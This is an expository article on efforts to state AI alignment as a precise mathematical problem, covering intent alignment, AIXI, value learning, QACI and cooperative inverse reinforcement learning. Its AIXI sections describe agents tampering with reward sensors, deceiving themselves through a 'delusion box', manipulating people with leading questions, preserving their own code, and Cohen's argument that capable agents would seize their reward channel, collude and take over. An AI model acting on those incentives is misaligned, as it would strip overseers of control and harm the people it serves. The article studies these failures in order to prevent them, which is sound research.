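# Attempts to state AI alignment as a precise mathematical problem

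## What a precise statement of the alignment problem would have to contain

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what people want them to do. Most discussion of it uses ordinary language, but a smaller group of researchers draws on decision theory, machine learning and the theory of computation to try to state all or part of the problem mathematically. A formalization of this kind gives every term a mathematical definition, so that someone could prove that a method for aligning AI works, or that no method can. Researchers have tried this for an idealized agent with a fixed goal, a robot that must work out what its owner wants, an agent that has to accept shutdown, and a model with information its overseers cannot check. The attempts vary a great deal in how much they define and in how much of the original concern their definitions capture.

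### The informal problem

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (April 2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The alignment problem is then to build powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano gave this kind of alignment a more specific name, intent alignment.

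The definition concerns only the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Suppose A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because A was trying to do what H wants, even though it was wrong about what that was. An assistant can still be aligned if it misreads an instruction, fails to foresee a side effect, or builds an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

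Christiano also called the definition "extremely imprecise", and left it that way on purpose. He expected some sharper concept to lie behind it, but thought this might not become clear until the field had made significant progress. The main difficulties are the phrases "trying" and "what H wants". There is no agreed way to say what a machine learning system is trying to do. Equating its aim with the objective its designers optimized it for seems to be a mistake, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximize it. Christiano thought "what H wants" was even worse. Working out what that phrase means, in a form that could guide an AI's behaviour, is itself part of the alignment problem.

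Two robots might both buy apples, one because it believes H likes them and the other because its training left it with a fixed habit of buying them. By Christiano's definition, the first is aligned and the second probably isn't. But the definition includes no measurement that would tell them apart, so two researchers who disagreed about a particular robot might never settle the question.

### What a conjecture has

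Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is precise by comparison. It states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as in 10 = 3 + 7 and 28 = 5 + 23. "Even", "prime" and "sum" can all be defined in terms of counting. Mathematicians who believe the conjecture and those who doubt it agree that a valid proof would establish it and a single counterexample would refute it. They also agree that the question is still open, although computers have confirmed the conjecture for every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸.

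Three questions measure how close a formalization of alignment comes to having this character while still being about alignment:

1. Are all its terms defined?
2. Would people who disagree accept the same thing as settling it?
3. Would an answer tell us anything about real AI systems?

Goldbach's conjecture fully meets the requirements for definitions and agreement, but it has nothing to do with AI. Christiano's sentence is plainly about the systems people worry about, but it leaves its main terms undefined. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from trying to meet the requirements for definitions, agreement and relevance to those systems all at once.

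Defining every term exactly does not ensure that a statement is the intended one. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write formal proofs, provides an example. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a computer checks such proofs down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers from 6 upwards, replacing p + q = n with (p + q) − n = 0. The two equations are equivalent on paper. But in Lean, subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every such n. All six proof checkers that Karazoupis used accepted the result. In an exact count over 999,998 even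 numbers, the pair added up to n only when n was 6.

The slip can also go the other way. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such proofs, includes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A reader who knows Lean spots this at once, but longer statements are harder to vet. The post describes an attempt to formalize the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in which the statement alone needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's standard library. Geometers know what those lines are supposed to define, but nobody has a comparable understanding of "trying" or "what H wants" against which to check a formal version.

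### A definition is not yet a problem

Gordon Worley's 2018 series of posts, *Formal Alignment*, tried to define alignment mathematically. The stated aim was a definition precise enough to verify mathematically whether a proposed mechanism would achieve alignment.

Worley began with utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If H likes oranges best, then apples, then an empty bowl, the numbers 10, 4 and 0 will do, and so will 3, 2 and 1 if only the order matters. Write U_H for the person's utility function and U_A for the AI's. Requiring the two to be equal asks too much, since the AI may have preferences about matters that leave people indifferent. Requiring U_A to be at least as large as U_H everywhere makes little sense either, because the numbers of two different agents have no common scale. Worley therefore compared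 only the orderings. A is aligned with H over a set of choices X if, for all x and y in X,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

The formula "U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)" was meant to make A share every preference H has, and to leave A free to prefer either option where H has no preference. It does neither. If an AI assigns 0 to everything, U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) always holds, so an AI with no preferences counts as aligned with everybody. Where H is indifferent, the implication runs in both directions and forces A to be indifferent too. Replacing both "≤" signs with "<" fixes both faults. Errors like this are common in mathematics and do no lasting harm there, because readers can find them in a few minutes when the formula is exact. Nobody could check the phrase "trying to do what H wants" in the same way.

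Worley then rejected utility functions for a different reason. Real people have incomplete or inconsistent preferences, which no utility function fits, so Worley used rougher preference orderings instead. Worley also had to specify what the set X contains, since beliefs, actions and outcomes are different kinds of thing. Worley built X out of "noemata", a term from philosophy for the objects of conscious experience, or roughly, thoughts. This assumed that any AI with general intelligence will be conscious. It also meant that A and H could no longer share one set of choices, since each has only a model of the other and can't have the other's thoughts.

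The final version has two conditions. Whenever A's model of H ranks one thought at least as high as another, A must rank them that way too. Whenever H's model of A ranks one thought at least as high as another, H must too. Roughly, the AI has to learn the person's values, and the person has to know enough about the AI to believe that it did. Worley wanted both conditions because an AI bound only by the first could pass with a very crude model of H, and an AI bound only by the second could pass by deceiving H.

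Worley's definition has some merit as an analysis of what people mean by alignment, and it requires that H be able to know, which many later formalizations leave out. But it is worse as mathematics than the version it replaced. It doesn't define "thought" or "experience" mathematically. Its notation also makes A's model of H's preferences a subset of A's own preferences, and if this is ordinary set notation, the first condition holds automatically for every A and H. Worley surely didn't mean that, but the text doesn't contain enough information to determine the corrected formula.

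Even if someone fixed all of this, the result would still be a definition. It would sort pairs of agents into aligned and unaligned, as the definition of "prime" sorts numbers, but a mathematical problem also needs a claim to prove. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, uses the definition of a prime to make a claim about every even number greater than 2. A corresponding claim for alignment might be that there is a training procedure that, for every person H in a certain class, has at least a 99% probability of producing an AI aligned with H. Stating this precisely would require specifying the class of people, what the procedure can observe about them, and how much computing power it may use. Worley's statement included no such claim, so it led to a call for more research on human values and conscious experience rather than to a theorem. Worley also conceded that combining the thoughts of many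 people into one "humanity" would probably require solving many fundamental questions of ethics.

### A shared vocabulary

Later formalizations mostly avoid referring to thoughts and experiences and use a few standard concepts instead. The example of a robot that buys fruit is enough to introduce nearly all of them.

Each day the robot buys an apple or an orange and puts it on H's plate, and each evening it looks at the plate. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action for every history of observations. For example, one policy is to buy an apple on the first day, then buy the same fruit again if the plate was empty the evening before and switch if it wasn't. A policy covers every possible sequence of evenings, including those that never happen, so theorists usually state guarantees about policies rather than single actions.

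A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step and is built or trained to accumulate. The robot might receive 1 each evening it finds the plate empty and 0 otherwise, so a week with five empty plates is worth 5. Reward differs from utility because it reaches the robot through a sensor pointed at the plate, while H's utility function ranks what actually happens to H, whether or not any device records it.

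That gap makes the empty plate a *proxy*, a measurable objective used in place of the one people care about. The designer wants H to eat fruit that H enjoys, but a robot that throws each apple into the bin just before evening gets full reward and leaves H hungry.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to possible worlds before it has observed anything. Say the robot starts with probability 0.7 that H is an apple person and 0.3 that H is an orange person. Say also that apple people leave an apple uneaten one day in ten, and orange people eight days in ten. The robot serves an apple and finds it untouched. By Bayes' rule the probability that H is an orange person becomes

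(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77,

and the robot should switch to oranges. Had it started with probability 0 for orange people, no number of uneaten apples would have moved it. A good deal in the theory of ideal agents hangs on the choice of prior.

All of this fits into a standard model called the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which describes an agent acting in a world whose state it cannot fully see. A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). Here the hidden state is H's taste, which never changes, so T always keeps the state the same. The figures 0.1 and 0.8 are two of the observation probabilities. R is the average reward for a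 fruit given a taste, which for an apple is 0.9 with an apple person and 0.2 with an orange person. This description omits the bin. To cover cheating, a designer has to add "tip the fruit away" to the set of actions, and a proof about the smaller model would not apply to a robot that can reach the bin.

The last concept, *NP*, comes from the theory of computation and depends on the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Suppose we want to know whether a map of 100 regions can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. There are 3¹⁰⁰ colourings to try, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, but checking a finished one takes at most 4,950 comparisons, one for each pair of regions. A check like this runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes"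 has a proof of moderate length that a checker can verify in polynomial time. This matters to alignment because it describes how a weak overseer can verify the work of a much stronger system, provided the system supplies the right kind of proof.

### Stated problems in 2026

AI systems have begun to solve major open problems in mathematics, which has raised the value of an exact statement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and a Google DeepMind agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the DeepMind team took only problems already stated in formal logic, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who compiled the list of Erdős's problems, had first had to work out the most sensible reading of the ambiguous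 ones. In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, a result that Scientific American reported as certified in Lean. Progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture bearing on how the primes are distributed, was also fast. On 10 August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt by its model Claude that failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related bound. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. He did not publish the text version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do so before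 anyone had understood the argument because Lean's library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Goldbach's conjecture is still open, though the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in September, in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), that an OpenAI model had proved a weaker related result. A safety question stated in the same form could plausibly be answered within months, and people would need to understand the question far better than the proof. Few safety questions are in that form yet. The no-coincidence conjecture, about explaining the behaviour of neural networks, comes nearer than most, and researchers dispute whether the rest of alignment should be forced into it.

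## AIXI and the goal it is given

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published an equation for an ideally intelligent agent, which he named AIXI. Hutter was formalizing intelligence rather than alignment, but the equation looks like a good place to start because every symbol in it has a mathematical definition, apart from a few parameters that the user has to set. AIXI collects as much reward as it can, and whether that benefits anyone depends on where the reward comes from. Researchers who wanted to use AIXI to study alignment have therefore spent much of their effort on what to replace the reward with.

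### The equation

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, and this continues until a final cycle m. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the rule by which it chooses, which in full is

a_k := argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m.

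The equation is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each program q is a guess about the world that prints observations and rewards when given the agent's actions. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight in the sum. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. Ray Solomonoff proposed this prior, a numerical version of Occam's razor, in 1964 for predicting sequences. AIXI learns only by dropping programs whose output contradicts what it has already seen. It plans using the alternating sums and maxima, which average over the possible next observations and rewards, pick the best action in each case, and repeat up to cycle m.

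Take the robot that buys fruit for H and earns 1 for each empty plate, and let it run for two days. A real universal machine has infinitely many programs, but suppose there are only three:

- a 3-bit program in which H eats apples and leaves oranges, with weight 1/8;
- a 4-bit program in which H eats oranges and leaves apples, with weight 1/16;
- a 5-bit program in which H eats both, with weight 1/32.

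If the robot serves an apple on the first day, the 3-bit and 5-bit programs print a reward of 1, and a second apple earns another 1. The 4-bit program prints 0. That would rule out the other two programs, so the robot would switch to an orange and earn 1 on the second day. The value of starting with an apple is

(1/8 + 1/32) × 2 + 1/16 × 1 = 12/32.

Starting with an orange is worth (1/16 + 1/32) × 2 + 1/8 × 1 = 10/32, so AIXI serves the apple.

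Suppose the robot has a third action, tipping the fruit into the bin before evening. All three programs then print a reward of 1 on both days, so the action is worth 7/32 × 2 = 14/32. AIXI bins the fruit, and H goes hungry. The equation has worked as Hutter intended, but the designer made a mistake by using an empty plate as the reward.

The optimality results for AIXI concern reward too. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the core assumptions are a computable environment, Solomonoff's prior and a fixed time horizon or discounting scheme. Under these assumptions, AIXI maximizes expected reward averaged over all computable environments. Shane Legg and Hutter turned that average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. But an average over all computable environments is a strange standard for a machine that has to work in one of them. Bill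 Hibbard pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because it would start without the knowledge of roads that is built into ordinary driving software.

### Agents that can rewrite their inputs

The bin is one example of a general problem, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent also chooses a program for the box, which can replace the data from the world with anything the agent likes. Ring and Orseau kept AIXI's method of planning and varied the utility function to see which agents would use the box to deceive themselves.

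A reward maximizer would use the box if it were confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Setting the box to print the maximum reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent gets perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 2/3 if r̄ is 0.5, and about 0.91 if r̄ is 0.9. Raising r̄ raises the threshold, but as long as r̄ is below 1, enough evidence that the box exists will lead the agent to use it.

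Two of the other agents also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations, and faking the right observations is quicker than bringing them about. The other gets utility from predicting its inputs correctly, so it uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because inputs it wrote itself can't rule out any hypotheses about the world. But an agent that only wants to learn has no particular reason to do tasks for people.

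Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They considered a simplified case in which the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always gives itself zero reward. Here the optimal reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because with the box set to 1, it can lose reward only if its program is replaced. Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" backed by "arguments" where they couldn't give full proofs, and the result about preserving code depends heavily on the simplified case.

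Replacing the sum of rewards with a more elaborate function of what the agent sees does not help much either. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a 2012 post, describes a version of AIXI that assigns a single utility to its whole history of actions and observations, but the delusion box still controls the observations. As Arbital's *Environmental goals* points out, a capable enough agent has ways other than the intended one to produce any percept it is built to want.

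### Uncertainty about the utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed doing without reward and making the agent uncertain about which utility function is the right one. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, such an agent considers every possible future history and scores it by the utility functions that would be probable if that history came about. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximizes

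Σ_h P(h | past, a) Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

P(h | past, a) is an ordinary prediction. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h. A fruit robot of this kind gains nothing by emptying the plate itself, provided P(U | h) is defined so that a plate the robot emptied is not evidence about H's tastes.

Someone has to specify P(U | h), and a careless choice brings back tampering in another form. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to an apple person and an orange is worth 0.6 to an orange person, because the local oranges are poor. The robot thinks H is equally likely to be either. Asking H openly and serving whatever H names has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. But the robot could also ask a leading question to which everyone answers "apples". If P(U | h) treats that answer as proof that H is an apple person, the apple function gets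 probability 1 and the plan scores 1, so the robot asks the leading question.

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) works out when certain agents face this temptation and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if it works like Bayesian updating, so that the agent can't manipulate what it will learn. An uninfluenceable robot knows that everyone answers "apples" to the leading question, so it learns nothing from the answer. It stays at 50–50 and can do no better than 0.5 with an apple, so it asks openly. The paper also mentions an algorithm that has an incentive to reveal a secret password while nominally asking for it, because it is rewarded when the user types the password correctly.

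Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to reward itself. An agent wireheads when it tampers with its reward sensor to get more reward. Their agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function rather than as the thing to maximize, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to wirehead. These proposals move the difficulty to the link between evidence and values, because the agent needs to know how H's answers or rewards depend on what H wants. Later work on assistance games tries to provide that link by modelling how a person with a goal behaves.

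### A goal written out as mathematics

Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, of the alignment group Orthogonal, tried to write the whole goal as a mathematical expression, in a scheme called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). A person opens a file containing a question on a computer and, some time later, saves a file containing an answer. This happens once in reality. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson try to define what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else.

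The first counterfactual question is something like "return a good scoring of actions". The answer has to be a piece of formal mathematics that gives each available action a score between 0 and 1 when evaluated. The AI's goal is to pick an action that scores well. It has to estimate the score, as a mathematician might estimate a well-defined number that would take too long to compute. Because the AI never receives the score through a sensor, interfering with a camera would not change it.

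To define the number, Leake and Persson have to locate one particular computer file in the mathematics of all possible universes. Their construction has four main steps:

1. Put a distribution over possible universes, each one a computation on a universal quantum Turing machine.
2. Search for pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits a state of the world into the question file and everything else, and g puts the world back together with a different file in its place. A pair counts for more if it is simple and fast, and if the altered world shares more of its past with the original.
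3. Locate the answer file in the future of the altered world in the same way.
4. Evaluate the answers as mathematics, and combine the resulting scoring functions according to their weights.

Orthogonal deliberately chose files. A comment under *orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* says that "maximize diamonds" would be a harder target, because it requires a definition of diamond that survives changes in the AI's understanding of physics. Pointing at data that a human causally affects is supposed to be easier, but it makes the outcome depend on that human. If the person in the interval really wanted diamonds, QACI would produce them.

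The result is a lot of mathematics with important parts missing. Each answer carries a signature of 2³¹ bits, about 268 megabytes, produced by a function deliberately made to require a lot of computation. Leake and Persson list the properties this function must have but do not construct it. They also assume the AI that turns a scoring function into a good action. For combining the scoring functions, they suggest either an average or a bargaining rule, using a symbol that they explain as "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure". An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, acknowledges that an extraction function would return "garbage" in the great majority of other worlds. It expresses the hope that the cases where the function works will outweigh the noise, which is the central claim of the scheme. No theorem shows that the answer the scheme locates is the one a real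 person would have given, and it is hard to see what a proof would start from.

### Would a capable agent tamper with its reward?

Most people who train agents use a reward signal, not something like QACI. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent trained this way would try to take control of the signal. They trace the problem to an ambiguity that no observation can remove. When people send a large reward to show that they like something, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself.

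Their thought experiment gives the designers a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two models fit all the agent's past data equally well. In the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the "proximal" model it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, and from then on the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

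In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
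5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, it is probably possible for it to take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

Cohen and Hutter wrote in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent.

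Some of the assumptions clearly fail for some agents, and Cohen gives chess programs as an example. "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a model that includes Earth and a computer simulating the game, so a chess agent would never test the more complex model. The argument also fails for agents with short time horizons. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, the world is 0.7 good, and the paper test loses the agent 1 unit of reward. If the proximal model is right, controlling the camera gains 0.3 per step. The test is worth running only if 0.01 × 0.3 × T is greater than 1, so the agent must care about at least 334 future steps. An agent that cares about only the next five won't run it. Cohen has also deliberately designed an agent to violate the assumption about rational planning, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents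 that satisfy it.

A deeper objection is that agents trained on reward may not care about reward at all. Alex Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" that reward is better understood as something that shapes an agent during training. Breeding from the dogs that perform best at a task produces good performers, but those dogs needn't know that they were selected. Cohen replies that an agent dropped into a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out from its observations what counts as success. Whatever observation it uses to do this plays the role of reward, and the agent can interfere with it. This is a good answer for agents that keep learning their goals after deployment. It is weaker for a system whose goals were fixed in training, and it doesn't settle what those goals would be.

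The interviewers also asked whether several capable agents might restrain one another. Cohen thinks they would more likely cooperate to secure all their rewards and leave humans out, since one could offer the others everything they wanted in exchange for not objecting. That assumes the other agents would also tamper if they could, which is the point in dispute. The argument as a whole is valid in roughly the way Cohen describes, with the uncertainty about the future contained in its assumptions. But "cheap", "rich enough" and "sufficiently advanced" have no numerical definitions, so people can accept every step and still disagree about whether the argument applies to a particular system.

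### Problems with AIXI itself

The equation would have defects even with a perfect utility function. One is its dependence on the choice of the universal machine U. Hutter, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), described AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined". Switching machines changes the length of each program by at most a constant, and the effect on prediction fades as data accumulate. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the effect need not fade for an agent that acts.

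In the fruit robot example, we could instead choose a machine with an extra 1-bit program, of weight 1/2. In this program oranges always earn 1, but if the robot ever does anything other than serve an orange, its reward is 0 forever. Starting with an orange is now worth 42/32, compared with 12/32 for an apple and 14/32 for the bin. If H eats both fruits, the oranges keep disappearing and nothing the robot sees contradicts this program, so the robot could run for years without trying an apple. Leike and Hutter proved more generally that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount. They also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter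 had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal and counted this in its favour, but a robot that serves fruit at random is Pareto optimal too.

AIXI is also uncomputable, because no algorithm can identify every program that runs forever without printing its next observation. In a 2012 paper, Hutter called AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, with no way to tell when it has. Later work established this for close approximations to AIXI, but the exact version may be harder to compute.

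Programs that stop printing also leave a gap in the probabilities. For example, a history may have probability 0.5 while its possible continuations add up to 0.4, leaving 0.1 unaccounted for. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) had to interpret this gap to extend AIXI from reward to a much wider class of utility functions. Researchers usually treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and evaluating each policy by the worst case consistent with the known probabilities.

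The choice between the two readings can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the interaction. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. On the death reading, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. On the ignorance reading, the history continues somehow, and each further step gives at least 1 because 1 and 2 are the only rewards. Counting those steps at that minimum, always choosing action 2 is worth Σ 2^(−t)(1 + 2^(−t)) = 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2. If 0 were a possible reward, the two readings would agree. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function, which rules out cases where waiting one more step is always better. They don't say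 which utility function to choose, and they call their analysis "exploratory and not very deep".

### An agent outside its world

AIXI's remaining defect is that it stands outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". AIXI considers only computable worlds but is itself uncomputable, so none of the worlds it considers contains an AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but never worries that the game might change the player. A real AI is an embedded agent. It runs on hardware that people can damage, copy or switch off, which the AIXI equation cannot represent.

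Wyeth and Hutter tested the most obvious repair, a version they call joint AIXI, in which one program generates the agent's actions along with its observations and rewards. Researchers had generally assumed it would fail, but apparently nobody had checked in detail. Wyeth and Hutter used about the simplest environment possible, in which the reward repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero. An adversary has to choose those actions, however, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose them itself. Rescaling the predictor so that its probabilities add up to 1 also lets it learn any deterministic environment in the class AIXI considers. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem.

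Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older approach that uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the oracle. An agent with such an oracle can consider hypotheses in which the world contains agents like itself, and it is easier to approximate than AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles, as well as a separate construction, to build Bayesian agents whose hypotheses include universes containing agents of the same kind. But AIXI with a reflective oracle still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to its own code.

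### AIXI and the three tests

AIXI is fully defined once someone chooses the universal machine, the horizon, and the sets of actions and percepts. Dewey's agent is fully defined only after someone supplies P(U | h), and QACI is not yet fully defined.

People can also settle disagreements about AIXI by proof, as Leike and Hutter did when they undermined its optimality results. Wyeth and Hutter's work on joint AIXI includes a numbered conjecture about whether AIXI's universal predictor always stays within a constant factor of joint AIXI's. Its terms are fully defined, but it concerns prediction, and proving or disproving it wouldn't show how to make an AI do what people want. The 2022 tampering argument is much closer to that problem, but people disagree about whether its assumptions will hold for real systems, which a proof can't decide.

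AIXI tells us less about real AI systems, which, unlike AIXI, have limited computing power and run inside the world they act on. Its main use for alignment has been to show that more intelligence doesn't fix a badly chosen reward. The robot that bins the fruit does so with the best planner anyone has defined, and it would still do so with a better one.

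## Assistance games: a robot that must learn what a person wants

Dewey's value learners need evidence about the right utility function, and in an assistance game that evidence comes from a second player. A person, H, knows the objective and a robot does not, but both are scored by it, so the robot does best by inferring what H wants from H's actions. The mathematics is exact, and several of the main questions have proven answers. Most of the objections concern how closely the person in the game resembles a real one.

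### The definition

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique for inferring what reward an agent is pursuing by observing its behavior. The paper identified two flaws in applying it directly to people. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning might end up wanting coffee for itself. The technique also assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there, which rules out explaining things to it or showing it where the spare coffee is.

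A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game consists of

- S, a set of world states;
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the person and the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability that their two actions turn state s into s′;
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ that describes what H wants, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players share;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior over the starting state and θ;
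- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The game starts with s₀ and θ drawn from P₀, and only H sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then observe each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

For the robot that buys fruit, θ specifies whether H prefers apples or oranges, and P₀ assigns probability 0.7 to apples and 0.3 to oranges. The reward is 1 when H eats a fruit H likes. Tipping the fruit into the bin now earns nothing, because the reward depends on what H eats and the robot's policy takes only states and actions as inputs. The robot can treat an empty plate as evidence about θ, but the empty plate has no value in itself.

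Cooperative games in which the players have different information are usually extremely hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only thing H knows that the robot doesn't, and it never changes. The game can be treated as a problem for a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything the two players both see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives H a rule, such as "eat the apple if you are an apple person, otherwise leave it". The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each pair (s, θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart for the coordinator that earns the same reward. An optimal robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its current beliefs about θ.

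However, the coordinator has many rules to choose from. With two actions for H and 20 possible values of θ, there are 2²⁰ rules, or about a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that H has full information to reduce the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor. The method also works when H is not perfectly rational.

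The optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could agree on before H learned θ. The 2016 paper acknowledges that nobody can program a real person to follow their half.

### Why the person should teach

A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows that an expert who works efficiently may be a poor teacher. A person, H, wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1. H goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

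Suppose θ is 0.49, so H very slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples infers a strong taste for staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If H makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. H therefore loses 0.02 on the first two items by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

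For any θ, the staples-only route is worth 92(1 − θ) in total and the mixed route is worth 51. H should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), while an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. H should do this even if the robot expects expert behaviour. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random settings of the reward, demonstrations chosen to teach the robot did better than expert demonstrations on every measure the team used.

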